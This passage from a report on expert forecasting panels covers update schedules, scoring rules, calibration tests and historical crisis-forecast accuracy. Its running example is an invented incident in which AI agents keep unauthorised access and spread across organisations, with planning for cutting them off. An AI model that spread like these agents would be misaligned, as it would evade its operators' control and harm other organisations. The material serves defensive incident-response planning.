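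Keeping the list short reduces false alarms. With four triggers instead of 20, each with the same 2% chance of a false alarm, the panel would meet unnecessarily on about one day in 13. Any member should also be able to ask for an extra round, as in New Zealand, because no list will cover everything.

Officials should stop treating a result as current as soon as one of these events occurs, even if the new round hasn't started. In their account of Montserrat, Aspinall and Wadge explain that a significant event changes the conditions under which the experts made their judgments. The old number can stay on display with a note that the panel is reviewing it. A result should also expire if a regular round doesn't take place, because otherwise readers couldn't tell whether the panel had stopped working or had nothing new to report.

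An extra round shouldn't normally move the next regular one, because officials need to know when to expect an estimate. In October 2016, the New Zealand team made an estimate a few days early to get back to its usual Monday schedule. But if an extra round ends only a few hours before a regular one, the facilitator can cancel the regular one to save the members time.

### What a quiet day does to 0.20

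In the invented incident, the panel gives a probability of 0.20 that the agents will keep their access and get into another organisation's systems within 72 hours of first containment. If 24 hours pass without this happening and the panel learns nothing else, the probability should fall because less time is left.

The simplest way to work out the fall is to assume a constant hazard, which means that the danger is the same in every hour until the event happens. If the hourly rate is λ, the chance of getting through *t* hours safely is e^(−λ*t*). A 0.20 chance of the event in 72 hours is a 0.80 chance of getting through them, so:

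e^(−72λ) = 0.80

λ = −ln(0.80) / 72 ≈ 0.0031 per hour

After 24 quiet hours, 48 hours remain, and the chance that the event happens in that time is:

1 − e^(−48 × 0.0031) ≈ 0.14

With a rolling window, by contrast, the panel asks every day about the *next* 72 hours. The time remaining never shrinks, so under a constant hazard the answer stays at 0.20.

| Quiet hours since first containment | Chance of the event by hour 72 | Chance of the event in the next 72 hours |
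|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 48 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 71 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The first estimate of 0.20 could have been right even though the probability fell to 0.14 after a quiet day. At the start, the event had about a 7% chance of happening on the first day, which would have raised the probability to 1, and a 93% chance of not happening that day, which would lower it to 0.14. The weighted average is (0.07 × 1) + (0.93 × 0.14), or 0.20. A panel should therefore expect many small falls and an occasional large jump.

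Officials who confuse the two windows may see 20% on Monday and 14% on Tuesday, conclude that the danger is easing, and send the night staff home, although the danger in the next hour has not changed. The number can fall even when the hourly danger rises. If the hourly rate rose by a third after the first day, the chance of the event by hour 72 would be 18%, still below Monday's 20%.

The rolling window can also mislead people in the opposite direction. Someone who reads "20%" every morning for ten days may think the chance of trouble over the whole period is 20%, when it is about 52%.

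Panel members can make the same mistake. If they repeat 0.20 for the original window after a quiet day, they raise the implied hourly danger by half, from 0.0031 to 0.0046, though they may think they are reporting no change.

The panel should print the start and end time next to every probability. The rolling figure better shows officials whether the danger has changed, while the original window gives the facilitator a single question to resolve and score. When the figure for the original window falls only because time has passed, the panel should say so in words.

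### When the hazard isn't constant

GNS Science makes the same assumption when it turns an eruption probability for several weeks into a risk for each hour that its staff spend on a volcano. The assumption is reasonable for eruptions that come without useful warning. But if activity were increasing by the hour, the calculation would understate the danger.

The choice of historical rate can also affect a forecast more than updating it does. *Bayesian Network Modeling and Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Eruption Forecasting* uses the formula 1 − e^(−*R*) to turn a monthly rate, *R*, into the chance of at least one eruption in a month. Between 1976 and 2000, Whakaari had about 0.15 eruptions a month that were large enough to affect the area beyond its crater complex, which gives a probability of 14%. From 2001 to mid-2018 it had four in 210 months, which gives 2%. The forecast therefore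 differs sevenfold depending on which period forecasters judge to be more like the present.

During an AI incident, a lack of reports can also mean that a break-in has gone unnoticed. Suppose an organisation had only an even chance of noticing a break-in from the first 24 hours by the end of that day. The probability for the original 72 hours should then fall to 0.17 rather than 0.14, because a break-in may already have happened.

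On the other hand, a quiet day is some evidence that the agents have lost their access. The panel originally gave them a 0.5 chance of keeping it and, if they did, a 0.4 chance of spreading within 72 hours. If investigators could be sure the first day was quiet, the chance that the agents had kept access would fall to 0.46. The probability of spread in the rest of the original window would then be 0.13, and the rolling 72-hour figure would fall from 0.20 to 0.18.

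These two corrections are small and in opposite directions, so 0.14 is a decent starting point for the second round. The facilitator can show it to members before they answer, and explain that it accounts only for the passage of time. This may anchor them, but otherwise each member would have to do the arithmetic under pressure, and some would forget.

### Small revisions and large ones

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines how good forecasters change their minds. It uses data from a 2011–2015 tournament in which people gave probabilities for world events and could revise them at any time. The main analysis covered 515 forecasters and 481 questions. On average, people made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and changed their probability by 20 percentage points when revising.

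The researchers grouped the forecasters by how often and how much they revised their forecasts. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in this version runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. An answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| | Frequent revisions | Infrequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.292 | 0.394 |
| Large revisions | 0.374 | 0.432 |

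The forecasters who made small, frequent revisions did best by a wide margin. Those who made small revisions did well mostly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so their success is not a reason for a panel to tell its members to move in small steps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with smaller revisions, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

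Forecasters in the tournament who revised often started out no more accurate than others but improved as a question went on. They also followed more links to news stories, so part of their advantage probably came from knowing more. The correlation between how often people revised and how accurate they were was notably weaker among the best forecasters, who already averaged about five forecasts per question. A panel that meets every 24 hours may therefore gain little from meeting every six hours, unless new evidence is arriving that quickly.

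People who re-entered the same forecast tended to be slightly less accurate, so a facilitator could ask members to justify an unchanged number as well as a large change.

The tournament's results may not apply to an incident, because half the questions stayed open for 81 days or more and much of the evidence was subtle, such as shifts in public mood. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in sport or drug trials. They are less worried about sudden political events, because the tournament included the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

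Evidence in an AI incident can arrive as it does in a drug trial, with long waits and then one decisive result. In the earlier example based on the Hugging Face breach, one discovery raised the panel's probability from 10% to 77%. A member used to moving five points at a time would have been badly wrong that afternoon. The panel should revise often when there is evidence to consider, and base the size of each revision on that evidence.

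### When the incident is faster than the panel

An update is useful only if it still describes the incident when it arrives. Collecting the evidence, holding the round and delivering the result must therefore together take less time than the incident takes to change materially. A change is material if it would alter what officials ought to do.

The volcano on Réunion is a hard test of this rule. Tadini and colleagues list its eruptions from 1998 to 2007, and for 27 of them they give the time between the first seismic signal and the start of the eruption. In half the cases it was about an hour or less. The volcanologists' rehearsal in 2021 took about 20 hours, including the analysis. A process that long, started at the first signal, would have finished before only three of the 27 eruptions began. A two-hour round would have finished before only ten, even if the evidence and the result had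 been delivered instantly.

The rehearsal dealt with a rarer and more dangerous kind of eruption, so this isn't a criticism of it. But this does show why the island's authorities don't wait for a panel. Under their emergency plan, they close the volcano's uninhabited caldera to visitors if an eruption starts inside it, and evacuate any threatened towns if one starts outside.

In a second invented AI incident, the agents need 12 hours to spread from one organisation to the next. The panel gets the logs after four hours, spends two hours on a round and needs another hour to get the result to officials. That makes seven hours, so the panel passes the test. But if the developer then takes six hours to shut down its agents, the shutdown finishes an hour too late, so the rule has to allow time for the response as well. One stage of the attack on Hugging Face moved at about this speed.

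A smaller first round could save some time. The facilitator and three members might spend an hour reviewing whatever logs are available after the first hour, then phone in the result immediately. That would leave officials almost ten hours to decide and act. However, the estimate would be based on little evidence, and three members might not be reachable within an hour at night.

For incidents this fast, the company and officials need to agree beforehand on who can cut off the agents' access without asking anyone else, which signs justify doing so, and how long the cut-off lasts before somebody has to renew it. Actions agreed in advance should be easy to reverse, since some alarms will be false. A developer can restart a test the next day, but cutting off a system that a hospital depends on could do more harm than the agents would.

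The panel can help with this in quiet periods by estimating risks in a few standard situations, such as the chance that agents found in one organisation's systems will reach another within 12 hours if nobody intervenes. During the incident, on-call staff act on the agreed signs straight away. The panel then meets to judge how likely the agents are to spread if the company restores access, a question that can usually wait a few hours.

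## Scoring the panel while the incident is still running

A panel that meets daily for two weeks issues dozens of probabilities before anyone knows how the incident will end. The facilitator can score some of them along the way and might catch a bad habit in time to correct it, but two weeks of answers provide little evidence about whether the panel forecasts well.

### Two ways to grade a probability

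Meteorologists worked on this problem first. At the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that nobody could gain from "playing the system". For a yes-or-no question, its simplest form is:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

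Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The invented panel's 0.20 forecast of spread scores 0.04 if the agents don't spread and 0.64 if they do. (Brier's original version also counts the opposite event, so it gives exactly twice these numbers. Atanasov and colleagues used that version.)

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

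Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The same forecast scores −ln(0.80), or 0.22, if the agents don't spread, and −ln(0.20), or 1.61, if they do.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a member believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The Brier score that the member should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The member can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only if *p* equals *q*. A member who believes 0.20 and says so expects a score of 0.16. Saying 0.05 raises that to 0.18, and saying 0.50 raises it to 0.25. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between *p* and *y*, the same member would do best by saying zero.

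Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call such rules "strictly proper". They warn that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a disaster happens once in 100 opportunities, and one panel member gave it a probability of 1 in 10,000 each time while another gave it 1 in 20. The first member was wrong by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of five, yet the first gets a slightly better Brier score (0.0100 against 0.0115, where lower is better). On the logarithmic score, the second member does better (0.081 against 0.092).

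The Brier score is fine for everyday questions, and members can check it in their heads. For rare and grave events, such as the public losing an essential service (probability 0.02), the facilitator should also use the logarithmic score. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who gave zero probability to an event that then happens, which is another reason to ban forecasts of zero.

### Calibration and discrimination

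A single average score doesn't tell members what to fix. To split it, the facilitator groups the forecasts by stated probability and uses a formula given in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023):

Brier score = Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

Group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *n* forecasts, all with probability *p*ₖ. The share of its events that happened is *o*ₖ, and the share across all groups is *o*. The first term is calibration error. The second term, which lowers the score, is discrimination, or how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The last term depends only on the events.

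Here are two made-up panels that answer the same 100 questions, of which 20 turn out to be "yes":

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.20 every time | 0.10 for 80 questions, 0.50 for 20 |
| Events that happened | 20 of 100 | 4 of the 80, 16 of the 20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.02 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty in the events | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 |

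Panel A is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because it can't tell officials which dangers to worry about. Panel B is far more helpful, though its 0.50 should have been 0.80. This error is also easier to repair, since the facilitator can tell members how often the events they rated 0.50 have happened so far. Brier found a similar pattern in 85 rain forecasts. It rained more often when the forecasters gave higher probabilities, but only half the time when they said 80% or more, so he suggested they adjust their scale.

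The split needs a lot of data. With thirty answers in five groups, each group has only six, so one extra event changes a group's frequency by 17 percentage points. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that after half a century, researchers still dispute the exact form of the split's terms.

### Questions that settle by tomorrow

The invented panel's main questions settle 30 days after their horizon ends, which is too late to help during the incident. The facilitator can add smaller ones that settle within a day:

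- Will investigators find another account that the agents used by 6 p.m. tomorrow?
- Will another organisation report a server name from the investigators' list in the next 24 hours?
- Will the company finish searching its backup systems by noon?

All of these concern what a particular person will have found, reported or finished. Nobody can reliably settle within a day whether well-hidden agents have done something.

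The facilitator should wait until the whole horizon has passed before scoring the longer questions, and then score every question in the batch. A 72-hour question can settle as "yes" at any moment, but it can't settle as "no" until the end. Suppose a panel correctly gives 0.20 to each of 100 separate 72-hour questions with a constant hazard. After one day, about seven events will have happened, and scoring only those would give the panel a poor average Brier score of 0.64. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes the same bias in data from the forecasting website Metaculus, where events that happen very soon are mostly ones that came sooner than expected.

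If a tournament allows revisions and averages each person's errors from their first forecast onwards, people can improve their scores by waiting for better evidence. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a Brier score that gives later errors more weight, on the grounds that forecasting gets easier with time. They tested it on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Their rule makes sense for picking talented people, but less sense for a panel whose early estimates may matter most to officials. Because a panel's members all answer at the same time, the facilitator can simply score each round separately and compare members only within a round.

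Even excellent daily scores may not show that members can predict the outcome officials fear. In the invented incident, the daily questions test whether members understand the agents' access and movements. A member can predict the next day's log search very well while knowing nothing about hospitals, and no daily question covers the last step of the event tree, which is whether agents that spread will disrupt an essential service. If the panel's probability of 0.1 for that step is far too low, the daily scores will not reveal the mistake.

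The same difficulty affects forecasts about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* looks for a link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, using the 38 of 172 questions that had known outcomes. Even a strong link would show only what accurate short-term forecasters believe about extinction, and those beliefs could still be wrong.

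The tournament also asked people to predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. Some of them were "superforecasters", people with proven records. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters in the best fifth at predicting others put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those in the worst fifth put it at 7%. People who are good at this probably understand the opposing arguments, but a panel whose members all understand one another can still be wrong.

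Grading the members' written reasons is also a poor way to score the panel. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), human ratings of forecasters' explanations had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. The raters gave too much credit for length and a factual style, and too little weight to extreme confidence, which tended to go with less accurate forecasts. Written reasons can still show where a member misread a log, but the facilitator shouldn't use them to score members.

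### How little two weeks can show

Because a single outcome shows so little, the usual approach is to evaluate many judgments together, as *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) explains. An incident panel can work out how many judgments it needs.

Suppose the panel keeps saying 10% about events that really happen 20% of the time. Officials would be preparing for half the trouble they were going to get. The facilitator wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided test that would wrongly accuse a well-calibrated panel 5% of the time. The required number of independent questions is approximately:

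*n* = [(1.96√(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84√(0.20 × 0.80)) / (0.20 − 0.10)]² ≈ 85

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Six questions a day for two weeks would give 84 questions, which would be just enough if the panel said 10% every time, but a real panel will spread its answers over many probabilities. The facilitator can find large errors sooner. If events that the panel put at 10% happened 40% of the time, about a dozen questions would usually be enough to detect the error.

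The larger problem is that questions from one incident aren't independent. Six questions on the same day may all depend on whether the agents still have access. If the answers within a day have a correlation of 0.3 (a made-up but plausible figure), 84 questions give only as much information as 84 / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or about 34, independent ones. Errors can also carry over between days, since a panel that misunderstands these agents on Monday may misunderstand them for two weeks. Its record would then show how well it understood this incident, but would be weak evidence about how well it will judge the next one.

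Facilitators will also want to check the record every evening. With an ordinary statistical test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate rises above the intended 5%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) presents tests that stay valid however often people check. They use e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet against the forecaster.

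In a simple version, the panel's facilitator could start with a total of 1, double it whenever an event given a 10% chance happens, and multiply it by 8/9 whenever such an event doesn't happen. If 10% is right, the expected multiplier is (0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 8/9) = 1, so the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the real frequency is 20%, the total takes around 70 questions on average to reach 20, so the method limits false alarms but still needs a lot of data. Each answer must also arrive before the next forecast is made, and overlapping questions need a more cautious version.

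Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, applied such tests to forecasting models for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. The models' failures were concentrated in distinct episodes, including the global financial crisis and the post-pandemic surge in inflation. They point out that a period of forecasts that are too low can offset a period of forecasts that are too high, making the full record look fine. A panel's facilitator should therefore look separately at the days after the incident changed course, even though that leaves even fewer answers to work with.

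### Testing the revisions

There is a way to look for errors before any outcome is known. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty the forecaster loses. For a probability *p*ₜ at time *t*, they define:

Movement = Σ(*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²

Uncertainty = *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Anyone who expects to lower an estimate tomorrow should lower it today, so the expected change in a rational forecaster's estimate is zero. In a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁), which therefore also has an expected value of zero.

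Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. At the start, the chance of two heads is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0, and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

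Now suppose that two alarms force extra rounds in the invented incident. The panel's estimates for the original 72 hours might go like this:

| When | Probability of spread | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| First containment | 0.20 | |
| Extra round | 0.40 | 0.0400 |
| 24 hours | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Extra round | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| 48 hours | 0.30 | 0.0400 |
| Settled as "no" | 0 | 0.0900 |

Total movement was 0.255, but uncertainty fell by only 0.16, from 0.20 × 0.80 to zero. The facilitator could have seen the imbalance by the 48-hour round, when movement had reached 0.165 and uncertainty had risen to 0.21.

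A single path that looks like overreaction doesn't prove it, because both alarms may have deserved a strong response when they arrived. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a single path starting at 0.20 would need a movement of more than about 2.2 before we could reject rational updating at the 5% level. Low movement on one path isn't evidence of stubbornness either. If nothing happens and the panel goes from 0.20 to 0.14, 0.07 and 0, the movement is only 0.013, but those revisions are correct under a constant hazard.

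The average over many questions is more informative. Augenblick and Rabin examined 3,408 forecasters' probabilities for 291 world events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The tendency was partly a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so it might be worth telling a panel member about their own excess movement.

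The paper suggests using its main test only when total movement is at least 3, which takes about 19 questions if each starts at 0.20. Even then the test is weak. In one simulation, it detected moderate overreaction in 10% of trials with ten questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. It also rarely detects a wrong starting point, because a panel member who begins far too low can still revise reasonably from there.

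The test works only if the question stays the same, so it suits forecasts for the original window but not for a rolling one, where the question changes each day. The panel should run it on each member's estimates rather than on the median, because the median of several rational people's estimates needn't move like one rational person's. Coarse rounding can also create false movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9%.

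### What to tell members

The evidence on whether feedback improves calibration is mixed. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) asked people which of two urban areas had more inhabitants and how confident they were. In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, neither learning the right answer nor seeing a score improved calibration.

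In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Those who were shown how their stated probabilities compared with the outcomes improved, but only between the second and third sessions. Learning the outcomes alone had very little effect. Panel members may therefore need to see a summary such as "events you called 10% happened 25% of the time", which requires a fair number of forecasts.

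Such training may only teach caution. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI model that was right 94% of the time, and researchers varied how confident it appeared. Only the people who saw an unduly cautious version became better calibrated. They gave fewer extreme answers, but they didn't improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A panel could similarly move its estimates towards 50%, which would improve its calibration score if it had been overconfident but wouldn't help officials find the real danger.

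Simply telling members to make smaller revisions would also be risky because people don't overreact to all evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A member who had overreacted to several minor alarms might follow the advice by barely changing their estimate when investigators found something decisive, like the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face breach. The facilitator should show members which revisions were too large, and review their responses to weak and strong evidence separately.

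The facilitator should probably send each member a private report every week or so, with the member's forecasts, the outcomes, a calibration summary and the movement figures. The report should give the number of questions next to each result and flag any result based on too few questions to be meaningful. The outcomes should go to everyone at once, because they are also evidence about the incident. The facilitator shouldn't publish a ranking, because a member who wants to come first may do better with a bold guess, even under a proper scoring rule that gives honest forecasts the best expected score.

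Panel members' weights should stay equal until the incident is over, because reweighting on so few questions would mostly reflect chance. Suppose the panel forecasts six independent events a day for two days, and each event has a true chance of 0.20. If one member says 0.20 every time and another says 0.30, the first will have the better Brier score only a little more than half the time. The second will score better about 21% of the time, and they will tie about 24% of the time.

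Feedback also causes a problem for Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains that experts who see the answers may widen their later ranges, which would violate the score's assumption that the ranges are independent. It also says that "Expert learning is not a goal". A standing panel does want its members to learn, so it should keep the questions used for training separate from those used to set weights. Any change in weights can wait for a review between incidents, when the facilitator can test it on questions that weren't used to derive it.

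### Weather forecasters and exercises

Weather forecasters have much better conditions for learning. Brier's colleagues used his score on experimental forecasts of rain and snow over six-hour periods. At four forecasts a day, a forecaster would have 85 outcomes in about three weeks and more than 1,400 in a year, from many different weather systems. Researchers could also test methods on working forecasters. Murphy and Winkler (1973) did this in three experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*.

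Not all the forecasters welcomed being scored. Brier thought most of the early criticism came from misunderstanding, or from disappointment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence. An AI panel should expect the same reaction, and it would be better to deal with it before an emergency.

A panel can use exercises to gain some of the experience that weather forecasters have. Twice a month, the facilitator could present four old incidents, hide the endings, and ask one scored question about each. That would produce 96 answers a year, which would be much closer to independent than 96 answers about one incident. Members could also make second and third forecasts as the facilitator revealed more evidence, which would supply paths for the movement test.

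There aren't yet enough well-documented AI incidents to train a panel on, so most of the cases would have to be ordinary computer break-ins. The facilitator should replace any case that a member recognises and include plenty of alarms that came to nothing. Most reports are about incidents that ended badly, and a panel trained only on those would learn to expect disaster.

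## How accurate crisis judgments have been

A new panel has no record, so officials will have to judge it by how similar groups have done. Volcanologists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts have all scored some of their forecasts, and the scores are mostly respectable. But most of those forecasts were about ordinary developments that people could check within weeks or months. The disasters that an AI panel would worry about most are rare, and there is little evidence of how well anyone can forecast them.

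### The Montserrat scientists

Of the groups with a published record, the scientists who assessed the Montserrat volcano worked most like the proposed panel. Aspinall and Wadge, who took part in the assessments, reviewed them for the years 1997 to 2011 and tested 110 of the probabilities. Most concerned events such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome. A forecast passed if its Brier score beat a baseline that knew only how often such events happen. Aspinall's slides give the counts:

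| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Life-critical forecasts | 61 | 14 |
| Other forecasts | 23 | 12 |
| All | 84 | 26 |

The pass rate for life-critical forecasts was therefore 81%, although both accounts print 83%, apparently by mistake. Some of the 14 failures concerned important life-threatening scenarios. The slide adds the word "cautious", which probably means that the scientists had overestimated dangers that never materialised. No hazard surprised them, and none was larger than they had allowed for.

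This is encouraging, but the test may have been fairly easy to pass. Suppose a hazard strikes in 20% of years. The formula on the slides gives the baseline a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who knows only the history and says 20% every year scores 0.04 in each quiet year. If Aspinall and Wadge compared forecasts with the baseline one at a time, that person would beat the baseline 80% of the time. Aspinall and Wadge were also grading their own colleagues. And because the same few dangers came up repeatedly at meetings, the 110 forecasts contain less information than 110 independent ones would.

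The committee's forecasts have been tested very little since then. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, lists five periods of lava flow, separated by pauses of 20, 25, 15 and 9 months. The fifth period ended in February 2010, and the volcano had still not erupted again by late 2023, although the earlier pauses gave reason to expect more lava within about two years. In late 2023 the committee said it expected no explosive activity in the coming year, a forecast most people on the island could probably have made (Discover MNI's *Increased “Unrest” at Soufrière Hills Volcano, Says SAC Report*, 2023). Activity was still low two years later (Discover MNI's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30*, 2025).

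### Experts at the start of the pandemic

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe 13 weekly surveys of American infectious-disease modellers, held from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, with about 19 in a typical week. They answered 73 questions, and the researchers could later check the answers to 48 of them. The researchers took a simple average of the experts' probabilities.

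The experts' long-range forecasts were impressive. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they jointly gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. Later that month, a model the federal government was using predicted 81,000. The actual year-end count was 336,802. This was within the experts' interval all five times they answered the question, although one interval started at 6,000 and another went up to 1.7 million.

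The experts did worse on the following week's cases. In the first four surveys, their combined median was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, but high and low misses cancel out in that figure. Accuracy improved after McAndrew and Reich began sending the experts weekly feedback on 9 March. The epidemic's growth also slowed in April, which made forecasting easier, so the feedback may not explain much of the improvement.

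McAndrew and Reich report that all 13 of the weekly 90% intervals contained the true number of cases. But Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, found that the number of cases exceeded 80% intervals published in March 2020. The interval for 22 March went up to 24,180 cases, and the count was 33,404. The interval for 29 March went up to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, a number that 15 of the 18 experts had not thought possible. Both accounts can be true because a 90% interval is wider than an 80% one, but people following the surveys in March saw the 80% intervals.

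The surveys also included paired questions like the ones a panel would ask about shutting down AI agents. The experts forecast cases in Georgia, Texas and Washington several weeks ahead, once for each of two reopening policies. For the policy closer to what each state actually did, the combined forecasts missed by 18%, 23% and 5%. For the other policy, they missed by 54% to 76%. There were only three pairs, and deciding which policy had happened took some judgment. Washington, for instance, reopened 25 of its 39 counties, which the researchers treated as closer to staying shut because the question was about reopening all 39.

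Recchia and colleagues also ran their own survey in April 2020. They asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four forecasts about the end of the year, each with a range that should have a 75% chance of containing the answer. This is how often the ranges did:

| Question | Experts | Public, best quarter on a number test | All of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 16% | 10% |
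| Infections in the UK | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts were far too confident, and the public were much worse. The median expert expected 30,000 British deaths, the median member of the public expected 20,000, and the official count was 75,346. The experts were a loose group of statisticians, modellers, clinicians and others recruited through social media, and they answered without preparation. The answers used to score three of the four questions were also estimates from a model. These limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

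Amateurs with forecasting practice do better against experts than the general public does. In early May 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted 197,000 American COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year, while the modellers predicted 256,000, which was closer to the actual toll. But Recchia and colleagues cite other pandemic questions on which Metaculus users appear to have beaten the experts.

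### What combining forecasts can and can't do

Computer models supply a much larger sample. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in American states and territories over 79 weeks. One model, the ensemble, combined the forecasts of the others. Its error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that projected last week's number forward, and it was the only model that beat the baseline everywhere. The ensemble ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, though it was the best model less often than any other. Its consistency is useful to an official, who has to choose a forecast before knowing which model will do best that week.

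The combined forecast in McAndrew and Reich's surveys similarly beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of 44 questions but rarely came first. Giving more weight to experts who had done well earlier didn't significantly improve the forecast, because the same people didn't keep doing well. This supports giving all experts on an AI panel equal weight at first.

Some of this is to be expected mathematically, because on the Brier score the mean of several probabilities never does worse than the members do on average. The median has no such guarantee. In the invented incident, the five answers were 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and the panel reported the median, 0.20. If the agents don't spread, the median scores 0.04 and the members average 0.10. If they do spread, the median scores 0.64, slightly worse than the members' average of 0.60, while the mean would have scored 0.56. Reporting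 the median therefore worsens the panel's score when the one alarmed member turns out to be right.

Combining forecasts doesn't help much when they all miss the same change. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Cases are harder to forecast than deaths because modellers can use a rise in cases to predict deaths but have no such early sign for cases. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the case counts states later reported.

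The ensemble often failed at these moments too, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped posting its case forecasts in December 2021. The 95% intervals in the last set it posted missed the true count in most places, even one week ahead. Most teams predicted too few cases while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking.

Forecasters had similar trouble elsewhere. In *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, an ensemble of case forecasts did not outperform a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that an ensemble performed worst during the first Omicron wave, even though all four teams were contributing then.

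People may do a little better than models when a trend changes. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers forecasts of flu hospital admissions in the United States. Admissions rose quickly and then peaked between October 2022 and January 2023. In that period, only one forecaster, which relied on human judgment, had 95% intervals that contained the actual number more than 80% of the time. It didn't qualify for the full-season comparison, so its result may have been luck.

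An AI panel should expect to be less accurate than the averages in these studies. Epidemic forecasters also submit forecasts in quiet weeks, which improves their averages, but an AI panel meets only when something has changed.

### Canadian intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, but a Canadian government unit has let researchers score its own. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached numbers such as 1/10 or 9/10 to their judgments, but the finished reports omitted them.

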